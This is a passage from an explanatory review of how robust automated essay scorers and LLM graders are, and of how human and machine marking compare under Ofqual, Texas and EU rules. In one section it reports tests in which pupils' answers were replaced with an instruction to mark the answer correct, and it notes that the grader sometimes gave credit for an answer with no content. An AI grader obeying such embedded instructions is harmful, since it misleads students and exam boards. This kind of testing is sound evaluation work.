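With the XLNet model, the three numbers raised QWK on ASAP from 0.767 to 0.786 and accuracy on the TOEFL essays from 71.8% to 72.8%. The defence therefore did not reduce agreement with human marks. But Jeon and Strube added the numbers to the model that divides by the average length, so doubling an essay would still roughly double the rest of the model's sum. Their results show that measuring content helps, but to show that length no longer matters, they would have had to lengthen some essays and mark them again.

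Removing length completely may also be a mistake. A 2020 paper, *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay*, analysed a large set of essays marked by highly trained raters and found that length affected the marks beyond what the writers' language proficiency could explain. Researchers disagree about whether this effect is a bias or a real part of writing skill.

### Separate checks for order and relevance

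Liu, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning*, added separate checks for sentences in the wrong order and essays on the wrong question, two faults that automated scorers often miss. One neural network learned to judge coherence from real essays, with their human marks as targets, and copies with the sentences shuffled, with a target of 0. A second network read the question followed by an essay, with a target of 0 if the essay was written for a different question. A third judged general quality. A final model combined the three results with hand-made features such as the number of grammar errors.

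The researchers tested the system on real essays and an equal number of altered ones, whose correct mark was 0. The table gives QWK for the full system and for two simpler versions, one with only the general network and one with only the hand-made features.

| Essays added to the test set | Simpler versions | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled copies | 0.12 and 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Essays on other questions | 0.17 and 0.18 | 0.88 |
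| Both kinds | 0.16 and 0.06 | 0.71 |

The low figures are about what any scorer that ignored the alterations would get on such a test. Suppose real essays average 6 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a scorer marks them all perfectly but gives each shuffled copy, which should get 0, the same mark as the original. Its average squared error is half of 6² + 1.5², or 19.1. The figure expected by chance is 21.4, so QWK is only 1 − 19.1/21.4 = 0.11. The full system's results show that its checks recognised most of the altered essays.

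It is unknown whether the two checks make scoring less accurate for ordinary essays. Liu and colleagues report a QWK of 0.773 on the original ASAP essays, slightly better than the best earlier system in their comparison, but they removed both checks for that test. A target score of 0 for every shuffled essay is also very harsh, since people in Kabra and colleagues' survey lowered the marks of shuffled responses by only 24% on average. A system trained this way could be unfair to an honest student who makes good points in a poor order. The final model also took word count as an input, and neither check was designed to catch padding.

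### Training on altered answers

Another approach is to add altered answers to the training set with the marks they should get. If the alteration shouldn't matter, the altered answer keeps its original mark. Philip and Tashu (2024), in *Phrase-Level Adversarial Training for Mitigating Bias in Neural Network-based Automatic Essay Scoring*, did this by replacing phrases. Their software picked out an essay's most important sentences, found the main keyword in each, and blanked out the words around it. The language model BART filled the gaps with new words. Another model then estimated how likely a new phrase was in essays with each mark, and the software kept the phrase only if it was clearly more likely at the original mark than at any other.

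The table shows QWK for one of their neural networks on four ASAP questions. The altered essays made up a third of the second test set, and the software replaced about 30% of the words in the sentences it changed.

| Question | Original model, ordinary essays | Original model, altered essays included | Retrained model, altered essays included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.695 | 0.590 | 0.764 |
| 3 | 0.756 | 0.607 | 0.769 |
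| 4 | 0.715 | 0.614 | 0.798 |
| 5 | 0.813 | 0.701 | 0.849 |

Retraining seems to have more than repaired the damage in that case, but it didn't always work so well. When the software replaced 40% of the words, a similar network's performance on question 5 fell from 0.828 to 0.609, and retraining raised it only to 0.638. Philip and Tashu also tested the retrained models only on sets that included altered essays, so it isn't clear whether retraining made the models better or worse at marking ordinary ones.

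A more basic problem is that nobody checked whether the altered essays still deserved their original marks. If a new phrase spoiled an essay's argument, training on that essay taught the model to ignore the damage. Training meant to reduce oversensitivity can therefore cause overstability. Liu and colleagues' shuffled essays instead train a scorer to lower marks for changes that matter. Using only one kind of altered answer may fix one fault but worsen the other, so a robust training set needs both kinds, with marks that people have confirmed.

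These networks are far weaker than the LLM graders of 2026, many of which have not been trained on marked answers. Developers can change an LLM grader's instructions instead, but in Jadhav and colleagues' experiment, two models still penalised informal language after being told to ignore it.

### Separate judgements and a visible formula

A design like Walsh and Ivan's, in which a formula turns an LLM's separate judgements into a mark, can limit how much a trick gains. Take an invented scorer that looks for five qualities in an essay and uses this formula:

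mark = 1 + 0.8 × number of qualities present

Padding that leads the LLM to rate the ideas as well developed would add only 0.8 marks. The formula has no term for length, so length can affect the mark only through the five judgements.

The limit holds only if the LLM judges each quality separately. If fluent writing creates a good general impression, it could change three judgements at once and add 2.4 marks. The small models that Huang and colleagues tested barely distinguished between their criteria. Asking about each quality in a separate request might reduce the problem, but each request would still include the same fluent text.

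The design also has drawbacks. Someone has to choose the qualities, and an essay that is good in a way nobody listed gets no credit for it. Fitting the weights usually requires human marks, which a plain LLM grader can do without. Walsh and Ivan's system did well in most of their robustness tests, but they tested it as a whole, so the results don't show how much of its performance came from the formula and how much from using capable models.

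### Why most flagged answers are ordinary

All these repairs depend on the developer having anticipated the problem. The second kind of defence is to try to flag the answers that the scorer will misjudge, so that a person can mark them instead. The rarity of such answers creates a problem for flagging.

Suppose 100,000 students take a test and 1% of the answers are unusual. A detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

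| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual answers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary answers | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

People have to mark 5,750 answers, of which only 800, or about one in seven, are truly unusual. In general, if p is the proportion of unusual answers, d the proportion of them that the detector catches and f the proportion of ordinary answers that it wrongly flags, then

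share of flagged answers that are unusual = pd / [ pd + (1 − p)f ]

Improving the detector's catch rate from 80% to 100% would raise this share only from 14% to 17%. Cutting the false-flag rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 45% and leave people with 1,790 answers to mark instead of 5,750.

The harm done by 4,950 false flags depends on how the testing company handles flagged answers. If a person marks them, the students lose at most some time, and the company still avoids 94% of the human marking. If a flag led to a mark of 0 or an accusation of cheating, the company would treat six ordinary students unfairly for every unusual answer it found. The 200 unusual answers that were not flagged get a machine mark with no warning. Some of those marks may be right, since the machine doesn't mark every unusual answer wrongly.

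### Off-topic essays

Flags for off-topic essays are among the oldest. ETS's Criterion, an online service that gives students feedback on their writing, used to detect such essays by comparing each one with 200 to 300 marked essays on the same question. This didn't work when a teacher had just written a new question. *Identifying off-topic student essays without topic-specific training data* (Higgins, Burstein and Attali, 2006) addresses this problem with a method that needs only the questions.

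The method represents each text as a list of numbers, one for every word except very common ones such as "the". A word's number is higher if the text uses it often, and lower if many other documents use it:

weight = (1 + log t) × log(D / d)

Here t is the number of times the word appears in the text, D is the number of documents in a large reference collection, and d is the number of those that contain the word. The similarity between an essay's list a and a question's list b is then

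similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √( Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ² )

This is 0 if the two texts share none of the counted words, and 1 if they have the same words with weights in the same proportions.

Higgins and colleagues compared each essay with its own question and 34 others, and flagged it as off-topic if its own question was not among the ten most similar. An essay that shares few words with its question can still pass, as long as it shares even fewer with most of the others. A fixed cut-off doesn't work well, because on-topic essays vary greatly in how much of the question's vocabulary they use.

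The method wrongly flagged 6.8% of on-topic essays and missed 22.9% of off-topic ones. Many of the misses come from the rule itself, because an essay unrelated to all 35 questions would still have its supposed question in the top ten by chance 10/35, or 29%, of the time. The better of ETS's two methods that did use marked essays wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 28.2%. If 1% of 100,000 essays were off topic, the new method would flag about 7,500, of which only one in ten would be off topic. Higgins and colleagues suggested a mild response to a flag, such as asking students to confirm that they had submitted the right essay.

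They built a separate detector for essays by students who made no attempt to answer. One such student wrote a letter that began "Dear Computer!" and apologised for her laziness. The detector used the essay's length, its overlap with the question, and words that address a reader, such as "hello" and "thanks". It missed about a quarter of these essays and wrongly flagged 3% of genuine attempts. But the non-attempts came from admissions tests and the genuine attempts from schoolchildren, so the detector may have partly learned to tell the two groups of students apart.

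A current LLM could read the question and the essay together, and would probably do much better than a comparison of word counts. Its false flag rate would still have to be very low, or most of the essays it flagged would be on-topic.

### E-rater's advisory flags

*Systems and methods for treatment of aberrant responses* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), an ETS patent, describes a wider set of flags. To detect repetition, the system divides the number of different content words in an answer by the total number of content words. Suppose the newspaper letter has 120 content words, 60 of them different, for a ratio of 0.50. If the student pastes it in twice, the ratio drops to 60/240, or 0.25. If similar essays average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.08, the system flags the doubled letter because its ratio is about three standard deviations below the average.

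This simple check would catch the trick that added almost a full mark to essays in Ravindran and Choi's experiment. But the ratio also tends to fall as honest essays get longer, because writers reuse words. A single cut-off will therefore flag some long essays that aren't repetitive.

An answer can be flagged if its similarity to the question is very low, because it may be irrelevant, or very high, because the student may have copied the question. Some warning signs are serious enough to flag an answer on their own, while others count only in combination. Under the patent, the cut-offs come from trial and error or from studies of each test. The patent's examples of aberrant writing include poems and highly metaphorical essays. An essay by Page's "fellow who is really different" might therefore be flagged, which would be a good thing as long as a person then read it.

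*Atypical Inputs in Educational Applications* (Yoon, Cahill and colleagues, 2018) describes where such filters fit into a scoring system. One can check the text as it arrives, for instance for random typing. Another can run after the engine has computed its features, and a third can check the mark and the engine's confidence in it. Yoon and colleagues also report how often filters stopped essays on a high-stakes English test with more than 2 million essays, where a person read every essay before e-rater processed it.

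| Reason for the flag | Share of essays | Average final mark, from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The first human reader judged the essay impossible to score | 0.47% | 0.04 |
| The engine judged that it wasn't English | 0.02% | 0.96 |
| The essay was too unlike the training essays | 0.95% | 2.65 |
| Part of the engine gave an unreliable result | 0.06% | 1.09 |

The flag for dissimilar essays was the most common, affecting at least 19,000 essays. Their average mark was 2.65, so many were quite reasonable. Yoon and colleagues say that ETS deliberately made this flag cautious. An honest student with an original essay is more likely to benefit from it than from the other three flags, which mostly catch very poor work.

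A useful flag should pick out essays that the machine marks badly, and the evidence is mixed. Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016) found in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty* that some of e-rater's flags did this more consistently than others. Foltz and colleagues tested the flags in Pearson's engine on about 24,000 essays from Texas that both people and the engine had marked from 1 to 4.

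| | Same mark | More than one mark apart |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1, flagged (717 essays) | 53.0% | 3.1% |
| Question 1, not flagged | 55.2% | 2.1% |
| Question 2, flagged (630 essays) | 58.9% | 3.8% |
| Question 2, not flagged | 60.7% | 1.4% |

Foltz and colleagues conclude that the flags work. The differences of about two percentage points in exact agreement support this only weakly, because so few essays were flagged that chance alone could produce them. The evidence on large errors is better, since on question 2 they were almost three times as common among flagged essays as among the others. Even so, the engine was within one mark of the human score on at least 96% of flagged essays, so re-marking them by hand would seldom have changed the mark by much.

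### Nonsense and memorised templates

Cahill and colleagues built their detector for BABEL essays from the same features that e-rater uses for marking, but combined them with a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. Unlike e-rater's linear formula, a decision tree can learn to flag vocabulary rarer than any real student uses. The detector sorted 41,260 test essays into BABEL essays and real ones without error.

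They also ran it on 434,656 other essays by real test-takers. It flagged 90, or about one in 4,800, according to the paper's detailed results. (The abstract's total of 76 covers only one of the five writing tasks.) Human markers had given 58 of the flagged essays a 0 or judged them impossible to score. They had given 31 others a 1 and the remaining essay a 2. The detector therefore raises few false flags, and few of those are likely to harm good writers. If no person is available, as on a practice website, Cahill and colleagues suggest giving a flagged essay a 0. That would be too low for the 32 essays that markers gave a 1 or 2.

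Its perfect test result is evidence only about BABEL, because the test and training essays came from the same generator. Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of content words in an essay. This measure separated nonsense from real essays well on four of the five tasks, but the two groups overlapped considerably on the fifth, where candidates compare two sources.

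Memorised templates are a more realistic danger. A template is a ready-made essay with gaps for the topic, and test-takers can find many of them online. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector built for the Pearson Test of English. The detector compares each answer with a list of known templates and with the question, allowing for small changes in wording, and counts the words that match neither. In a test on 106 answers, it found 32 of the 55 that relied heavily on a template and wrongly flagged none of the other 51.

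With only 51 such answers, a true rate of false flags as high as 6% could have produced none. On a test with 100,000 candidates, that rate would wrongly flag thousands of people. Before using the detector, Samant and colleagues adjust it on recent answers and have people check a sample of what it flags. People also find the task hard. In a separate exercise with 4,000 answers, two readers agreed only 77% of the time on whether an answer used a template. Readers often give the writer the benefit of the doubt until they have seen the same sentences several times. Software has an advantage because it can compare every answer with thousands of others. *AutoESD* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes ETS's system for finding copied texts, which also compares texts in pairs but keeps a person in the process.

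After each new version of the template detector, the share of answers it flagged jumped and then declined over the following months. Samant and colleagues looked at recent answers and social media and found that test-takers had switched to new templates. The detector may still have done some good, since online coaches increasingly tell candidates that a template isn't enough and that they have to write about the topic in correct English.

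### Routing by confidence

A system can also send answers to people when it is unsure of the mark, whatever the reason. Deng and colleagues tried this with their LLM grader, which marked each answer ten times. If enough of the ten marks agreed, that mark stood. Otherwise the answer would go to a person. The loosest rule required a bare majority to agree, and the strictest required all ten. The reported percentages imply the following results for every 1,000 answers.

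| | Answers the grader marked | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels, loosest rule | 982 | 222 |
| Two labels, strictest rule | 856 | 162 |
| Five labels, loosest rule | 928 | 378 |
| Five labels, strictest rule | 540 | 194 |

With two labels, the strictest rule sent people another 126 answers, and the grader had been wrong about 60 of these. That is a much larger share than in the base-rate example, because wrong marks were common. But 162 wrong marks remained, and all ten runs had agreed on each of them. With five labels, people had to mark almost half of the answers, and more than a third of the grader's remaining marks were still wrong. The grader was Qwen 2.5-72B, and current models would make fewer mistakes.

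Repeated scoring runs can all agree and still be wrong, because repetition reveals only random error. A grader that misreads a dialect or gives too much credit for polish may do so on every run.

Other measures of confidence have a similar weakness. Yoon and colleagues mention a 2015 essay scorer that uses a Gaussian process to estimate the uncertainty of each mark. Such a model is usually less certain about essays whose features differ from those of its training essays, so BABEL's bizarre vocabulary would probably raise its uncertainty. But if an essay has ordinary features and a false or circular argument, the model can give it the wrong mark with low uncertainty.

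Simple filters are sometimes more useful. Deng and colleagues also replaced pupils' answers with fixed texts, such as the single word "solution" or an instruction to ignore the directions and mark the answer correct. The grader rejected more than 90% of these. In some of the failures, it gave credit for the word "solution" by filling in the reasoning from the reference answer. On questions that ask for an explanation, a minimum length would catch such an answer before it reached the LLM.

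### Do flagged students face a different standard?

If people mark the flagged answers and a machine marks the rest, two students with equally good answers may get different marks because only one was flagged. The difference could be large. If an exam board had used GPT-4o's marks from Johnson and Zhang's study without adjustment, the average student would have gained almost a full mark by being flagged.

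Students already face different standards because some human markers are harsher than others, but which marker a student gets usually doesn't depend on what the student wrote. Flags do depend on the answer, so they can fall more often on some groups than on others. For example, a filter that flags answers with many errors will flag more language learners. Whether this helps or harms them depends on whether the human markers are more generous than the machine.

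Using one machine for everyone is equal treatment only in a narrow sense. If the machine is accurate on ordinary essays and unreliable on unusual ones, some students get much worse measurements of their work. Sending the unusual essays to human markers makes accuracy more equal, although students no longer all go through the same procedure. This works only if human and machine marks mean the same thing, which matching their averages doesn't ensure. The Cardiff researchers' estimates imply that ChatGPT would give about 67 to an essay that a human marker gave 80, so a strong student would gain about 13 marks by being flagged, even if the two averages were identical.

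An exam board can check for this by having people mark a random sample of unflagged answers, mixed in with flagged ones so that the markers can't tell which are which. If human and machine marks differ on the unflagged answers, the machine's marks need correcting before any routing is fair. The problem is smaller when a person reads every essay anyway, as on the test Yoon and colleagues describe, and worse when no person is available. In their study of a spoken practice test, the filter withheld marks from about 4% of the answers that people had been able to score.

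The ETS patent also describes a model that predicts how far the machine's mark will be from a human one, and that may use the writer's ethnicity, gender or native language to do so. If a machine is known to underrate one group, sending more of that group's answers to human markers could correct the error. But two students could then hand in identical essays and have only one read by a person, because of who they are. It would be better to find out which features of the writing the machine scores wrongly and base the flag on those.

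## How robust a system must be, compared with human markers

No defence makes an automated scorer perfect, but supporters of machine marking often argue that it need only be as dependable as the human markers it would replace. In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association points out that human markers tire, drift and contradict themselves, and says the question should never be whether AI is perfect. In one project it describes, AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses.

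The Association still wants people to oversee the marking. The argument for letting the machine's marks stand alone goes further, and it has four premises:

1. Exam boards are right to let human marks decide students' results, although those marks contain errors.
2. If a machine's marks contain no more error than human marks, they are at least as good.
3. This machine's marks contain no more error than human marks.
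4. Nothing else about human marking matters enough to outweigh that.

If all four are true, the machine's marks should count.

### Which human marks to match

Human marks are good enough to decide results partly because exam boards train their markers, check them against agreed standards, monitor them and re-mark scripts on appeal. Some boards also use two markers for each script. If one marker's random error has a standard deviation of 1 mark, the error in the average of two independent markers' marks has a standard deviation of 1/√2, or about 0.7. A machine that only matches a single marker would therefore be less reliable than two markers.

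Matching human markers can also be too low a standard. If a test pays people to read each essay in two or three minutes, a machine that marks equally well leaves students no worse off, but both sets of marks may still not be good enough to decide who graduates.

### Errors that cancel and errors that repeat

Two markers can be equally accurate on single answers and still differ greatly in how accurate they are over a whole exam. Suppose a student answers n questions, the error in each mark has a standard deviation of σ, and any two of the errors have a correlation of ρ. The error in the total then has a standard deviation of

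σ × √( n + n(n − 1)ρ )

For ten questions and σ = 1, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Typical error in the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 marks |
| 0.1 | 4.4 marks |
| 0.3 | 6.1 marks |
| 1 | 10 marks |

If ten people each mark one of the ten answers, their errors are nearly independent and largely cancel out. A machine that scores the student's way of writing too low may make the same error ten times. The difference is larger still for groups. Across 1,000 students who share a dialect, independent errors of this size would typically shift the average mark by only 0.03, while a one-mark penalty for the dialect would lower it by a full mark.

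Human markers don't always do better than automated systems. A single harsh marker who reads the whole script also repeats the same error on every answer. Markers can also share biases, and if most of them rate an argument lower because its grammar is non-standard, adding more markers won't remove the bias.

A board can correct repeated errors all at once, provided somebody looks for them. If the board discovers that the machine takes a mark off for double negatives, it can find and re-mark every affected answer, whereas nobody can list the scripts that a tired marker misread. In a 2013 chapter, David Williamson described the move to machine scoring as exchanging random error for systematic error, which he thought could be worthwhile if it helped people find and control the sources of error. An LLM grader may also give the same answer different marks on different runs, in which case it has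 both kinds of error.

### Equal accuracy on average

Evidence that a machine is as accurate as people usually consists of agreement figures, which a machine can achieve by relying on proxies for quality. McCaffrey and colleagues add, in ETS's 2022 guidelines, that disagreements between a machine and a person differ from disagreements between two people. Two people disagree mostly because of their individual quirks, while a machine and a person may also disagree because of a systematic difference that affects every similar answer.

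Even if the machine really does make fewer errors overall, the total can hide who bears them. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 answers are unusual. The machine badly mismarks 5% of ordinary answers and 35% of unusual ones, and people badly mismark 7% and 8%. (The two figures for unusual answers are the rates at which e-rater and a second reader were more than a point from a human reader's mark in the "Stumping" study. The other two are invented.)

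| Badly mismarked answers | Ordinary | Unusual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 4,950 | 350 | 5,300 |
| People | 6,930 | 80 | 7,010 |

Replacing human markers with the machine would spare 1,980 students with ordinary answers a bad mark, but give one to 270 more students with unusual answers. The machine is better if only the total matters, but a student who writes unusually would be more than four times as likely to get a bad mark as before. In a 2012 framework for evaluating automated scoring, David Williamson and colleagues defined fairness as comparable validity for identifiable and relevant groups. If the unusual answers came mostly from speakers of one dialect, the machine would fail that standard despite giving fewer bad marks overall.

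Showing that a machine is as robust as human markers requires a separate test in which both mark the same unusual and altered answers. Most of the perturbation tests described earlier have no human marks for the altered answers, so they can show that a machine fails but not that people would do better.

### The charge of a double standard

Ian Bauckham (2026), Ofqual's chief regulator, argues in *Ofqual boss* that even a technically perfect marking system wouldn't be acceptable if people didn't understand how it worked or who was responsible for its mistakes. He also stresses that students must be able to challenge their marks, which is harder when nobody can explain them.

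Williamson summarises a debate in which some philosophers argue that this holds machines to an unfair standard. Zerilli and colleagues accepted in 2019 that neural networks are opaque, but argued that human minds are almost as opaque. An examiner who gives an essay 14 out of 20 can offer reasons, but can't observe the mental process that produced the mark. On this view, AI already meets the human standard of transparency in some respects, and critics ask more of it than they ask of people.

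Maclure replied in 2021 that this compares machines with isolated individuals, whereas people make important decisions within institutions designed to correct individual judgement. A judge may be biased or inconsistent, but courts have procedures to limit the harm. Exam boards train and monitor markers and allow appeals for the same reason. Adams added in 2023 that human decisions are easier to understand because we know the social norms behind them.

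Maclure is right that the comparison should be between whole marking processes. This doesn't rule out machines, because a board can also monitor a machine, check samples of its marks and let people hear appeals. But some safeguards only work if markers make different mistakes. Suppose a marker misreads 10% of a certain kind of answer. If a second marker misreads 10% too, but independently of the first, both will misread only 1% of those answers. Running the same machine again might leave nearly all of the 10% uncorrected. So the second marker has to be a person, or at least a system that fails on different answers.

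Appeals have a similar limit. A person can re-mark a student's script fairly without knowing why the machine gave it a low mark, but without that explanation, the board may not know which other students lost marks for the same reason.

### Rescoring in Texas

Texas has used an automated engine to score open-ended answers on its STAAR state tests since December 2023. People review a quarter of the scores, and school districts can ask for a person to rescore a test. This is separate from the state's review of typed short answers. Districts made 2,758 requests on the reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026). More than 13,300 scores rose in 2026. The engine had given 58% of the original scores and people the other 42%.

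At first sight, the engine made more mistakes. But it also marked more answers. If people marked a quarter of them, they produced 42% of the raised scores from 25% of the marking, so raised scores were about 2.2 times as common, per answer, among those that people had marked. That would make people look worse. Neither conclusion is justified, because the number of raised scores is a product:

raised scores = answers marked × share sent for rescoring × share of those that rise

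The last two terms depend heavily on which tests the districts choose. KSAT, a San Antonio television station, collected figures from several districts, and its reprint of Menchaca's article gives the figure for Dallas.

| District | Tests submitted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | More than 5,100 | 34% got a higher score |
| Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City | 597 | 24% had a score change |
| Northside | 60 | 3 reached a higher performance level |
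| Somerset | 4 | 3 got a higher score |

Northside used modelling to choose a school where rescoring might help, and another district submitted nothing after deciding that rescoring wouldn't help. The responses submitted for rescoring are therefore not a random sample of all marked responses.

The answers that people marked first may also have been harder. The Texas Education Agency says it applies human judgement "where it matters most". Suppose the engine marks only easy answers and scores 1% of them too low, while people mark only hard ones and score 2% too low. People would appear twice as likely to score an answer too low, even if the engine would have scored 5% of the hard answers too low.

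A higher second score doesn't prove that the first was wrong. If all the raised scores came from districts' requests, about 21% of the requests succeeded. In Foltz and colleagues' older study of Texas essays, the engine and a human marker gave the same mark to somewhat under 60% of essays. If two equally good markers agree exactly on 60% of essays and their disagreements split evenly, the second will give a higher mark to 20% by chance. Districts have no reason to query a score that is too high, so the figures provide almost no evidence about answers that the engine overrates.

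The agency's case is mainly practical. Its spokesperson said that scoring every essay by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results. More than 3.2 million students took the reading tests in 2026, so the extra cost would be roughly $5 to $6 per student. KSAT's reprint reports that scores changed for fewer than 0.5% of the open-ended reading responses. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because nobody marked most of the others a second time.

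Rachel White, who studies education policy at the University of Texas at Austin, sees the tripling of rescoring requests as a sign that educators who read their students' essays increasingly disagree with the scores. She thinks the problem is trust in the scores, whether a machine or a person gave them. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, thinks districts have learned from one another and from the news that rescoring is worth trying.

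The numbers fit Matney's explanation slightly better. Corrections only doubled while requests tripled, so the success rate fell from roughly 31% to 21%, as it would if districts had begun to submit weaker cases. But in 2026 the state also began automatically rescoring, for free, the tests of students one point below the next performance level. This may have removed many of the strongest cases from the districts' requests, which would also lower the success rate.

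White also objects, with good reason, to the time and money that schools spend on this. A district pays $50 for each requested rescore that changes nothing. At that rate, Dallas's unsuccessful requests would have cost about $168,000. Dallas estimates that the automatic and requested rescores together helped five of its schools get a better state rating, and a student's score can decide whether they graduate. Whether a wrong score gets corrected therefore depends partly on whether a district has the money and staff to request a rescore. The automatic rule applies equally to all districts, but it won't help a student who is three points short because the engine scored an original essay too low.

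To compare the error rates, the state would need a random sample of answers marked by both the engine and ordinary markers. A panel of experts who couldn't see either mark would then decide what each answer deserved.

### Ofqual's rule against AI as the sole marker

England doesn't allow AI to mark regulated qualifications on its own, however accurate it is. Ofqual told exam boards this in September 2023. Its policy paper (Ofqual, 2024) gives two reasons: the regulations require human judgement in marking decisions, and bias, inaccuracy or lack of transparency could make the marks unfair. Better technology might remove the second objection but not the first. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor, which begins "A person", so no machine could meet it.

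Ofqual revised the policy paper on 16 July 2026. The announcement, published in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, says the regulatory approach "remains the same". That month, Bauckham also warned that AI can go beyond the rules people set for it, particularly in cases nobody anticipated, as Dyson (2026) reports in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*. This is a real risk, but examiners also sometimes have to go beyond the written rules, for example by accepting "hoverflies" when the mark scheme says "insects".

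The rule still allows AI to assist with marking, which caused a dispute in November 2026. The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents exam boards, had advised that teachers may use chatbots to help mark coursework. According to Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*, Will Van Reyk of St Paul's School in London objected that there was no evidence that general chatbots could mark fairly, and that teachers had no training to use them this way. The Council replied that AI must never be the sole or primary means of marking, and Ofqual repeated that it can't be the only marker.

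Requiring a person's involvement doesn't guarantee a second opinion. Williamson warns that a person reviewing an AI's mark may be anchored by it or approve it uncritically. It is safer for the person and the AI to mark separately and for someone to review large differences, although this saves little or no human marking.

In a working paper, Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for using machine marks in high-stakes exams under the right conditions. But he concludes that current evidence doesn't support a general case, and that a separate case must be made for each qualification. This could be demanding, because Ofqual already requires exam boards to take all the admissible evidence in a student's work into account. A board can easily show that it gave a neural network the whole essay, but it would be harder to show that the network used the second half.

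### What the validity frameworks require

Williamson reviews several frameworks for deciding whether machine marks are valid, all of which require more than agreement with human marks.

David Williamson and colleagues' 2012 framework has five parts. Developers have to show that the scoring features fit the construct and that the machine's marks agree with human ones. They also examine how the marks relate to independent measures of ability, whether they generalise to other tasks and versions of the test, and how using the marks affects decisions and behaviour. Developers repeat many of these analyses for each relevant group of students. Williamson and colleagues wrote mainly about machines that mark alongside a person, and they expected stricter criteria for a machine that marks alone.

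ETS's 2022 guidelines tell developers to check robustness to atypical answers at several stages of design. They set no universal pass mark, because the right threshold depends on what the test measures and how much harm an error could do. But they do give guidance on interpreting a statistic called PRMSE, the proportional reduction in mean squared error:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared difference between machine mark and true mark) / (variance of true marks)

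Here the "true" mark is the average a student would get from an unlimited number of equally qualified human markers, which statisticians can estimate if two people mark some of the answers. Comparing the machine with this mark is fairer than measuring ordinary agreement, because human markers' random errors don't count against the machine. But if all the markers share a bias, the "true" mark contains it, and reproducing the bias improves the machine's result. The guidelines discuss separately what to do when PRMSE is above 0.95, below 0.70 or in between.

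Casabianca and colleagues extended the ETS approach to generative AI in 2024. They ask developers to document the choice of model and prompt, show that marks are reproducible over time, report what is known about the model's training data, and compare the model's stated reasoning with the construct and with experts' comments. They applied the framework to GPT-4's marks on a writing test and judged the evidence too weak for reporting scores unless those marks were combined with marks from e-rater, human markers or both. They also warned that validation is slow and expensive, so an off-the-shelf model may save less money than it seems to.

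The International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers issued practical guidelines in 2025. Under these guidelines, developers should explain why they are using automated scoring, use a representative sample of well-marked answers to train any system that needs training, and document how the system detects unusual responses and where its design falls short. They should also review its performance during and after each exam and plan how to handle errors. One guideline calls for "bias-free methods", a standard that no human or machine marker could meet if taken literally.

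Some researchers would relax the demand for explanations. Ferrara and Qunbar proposed in 2022 that machine scoring should count as valid if its marks are at least as accurate as human ones and a significant portion of its features are explainable and relevant to the construct. Matching human accuracy would therefore not be enough on its own. A "significant portion" is hard to define, especially for an LLM grader, which has no list of features.

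### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems meant to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The Act doesn't specify what level of robustness is appropriate. An exception may cover some tools that only check marks people have already given.

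The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so developers need to check which date is in force.

### Why evidence from one test may not carry over

Bennett and Zhang argued in 2015 that a scoring engine can be validated only for use on a particular test with particular students. A feature such as spelling can be relevant in an English exam but irrelevant in a science exam. A proxy can also stop working, as length did in the untimed coursework that Perelman cites. Results also vary between institutions. In the OpRaise project, the same three models gave work the same degree class as the lecturers did far more often at Cambridge than at Manchester Metropolitan, although differences between the lecturers may explain part of that gap.

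Evidence that a scoring system is robust can go out of date even if the test stays the same. The curriculum may change, a company may update its model, and students may write differently once machine marks count. A trial in which students write for a human reader can't show how well the system will score their answers once they know a machine is marking them.

An exam board has some reason to trust a system on a new question if the system has marked many similar questions equally well and experts can explain why it should work on the new one. Williamson points out that English language tests meet this condition more easily because they use the same kinds of task repeatedly. School exams in England rarely reuse questions or try them out beforehand. Schneider and colleagues recommended in 2023 that people check a machine's marks on every new exam, and acknowledged that this would greatly reduce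 the savings.

A small check of this kind can also miss rare failures. If people re-mark n randomly chosen answers and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, which is 1% for 300 answers. Suppose again that 1% of answers are unusual and the machine badly mismarks 35% of those. A random check of 300 answers would contain about three unusual ones, and there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the machine would have badly mismarked none of them. A board that wants to know how its machine marks unusual answers has to collect them deliberately from students taking that exam and have people mark them as well.
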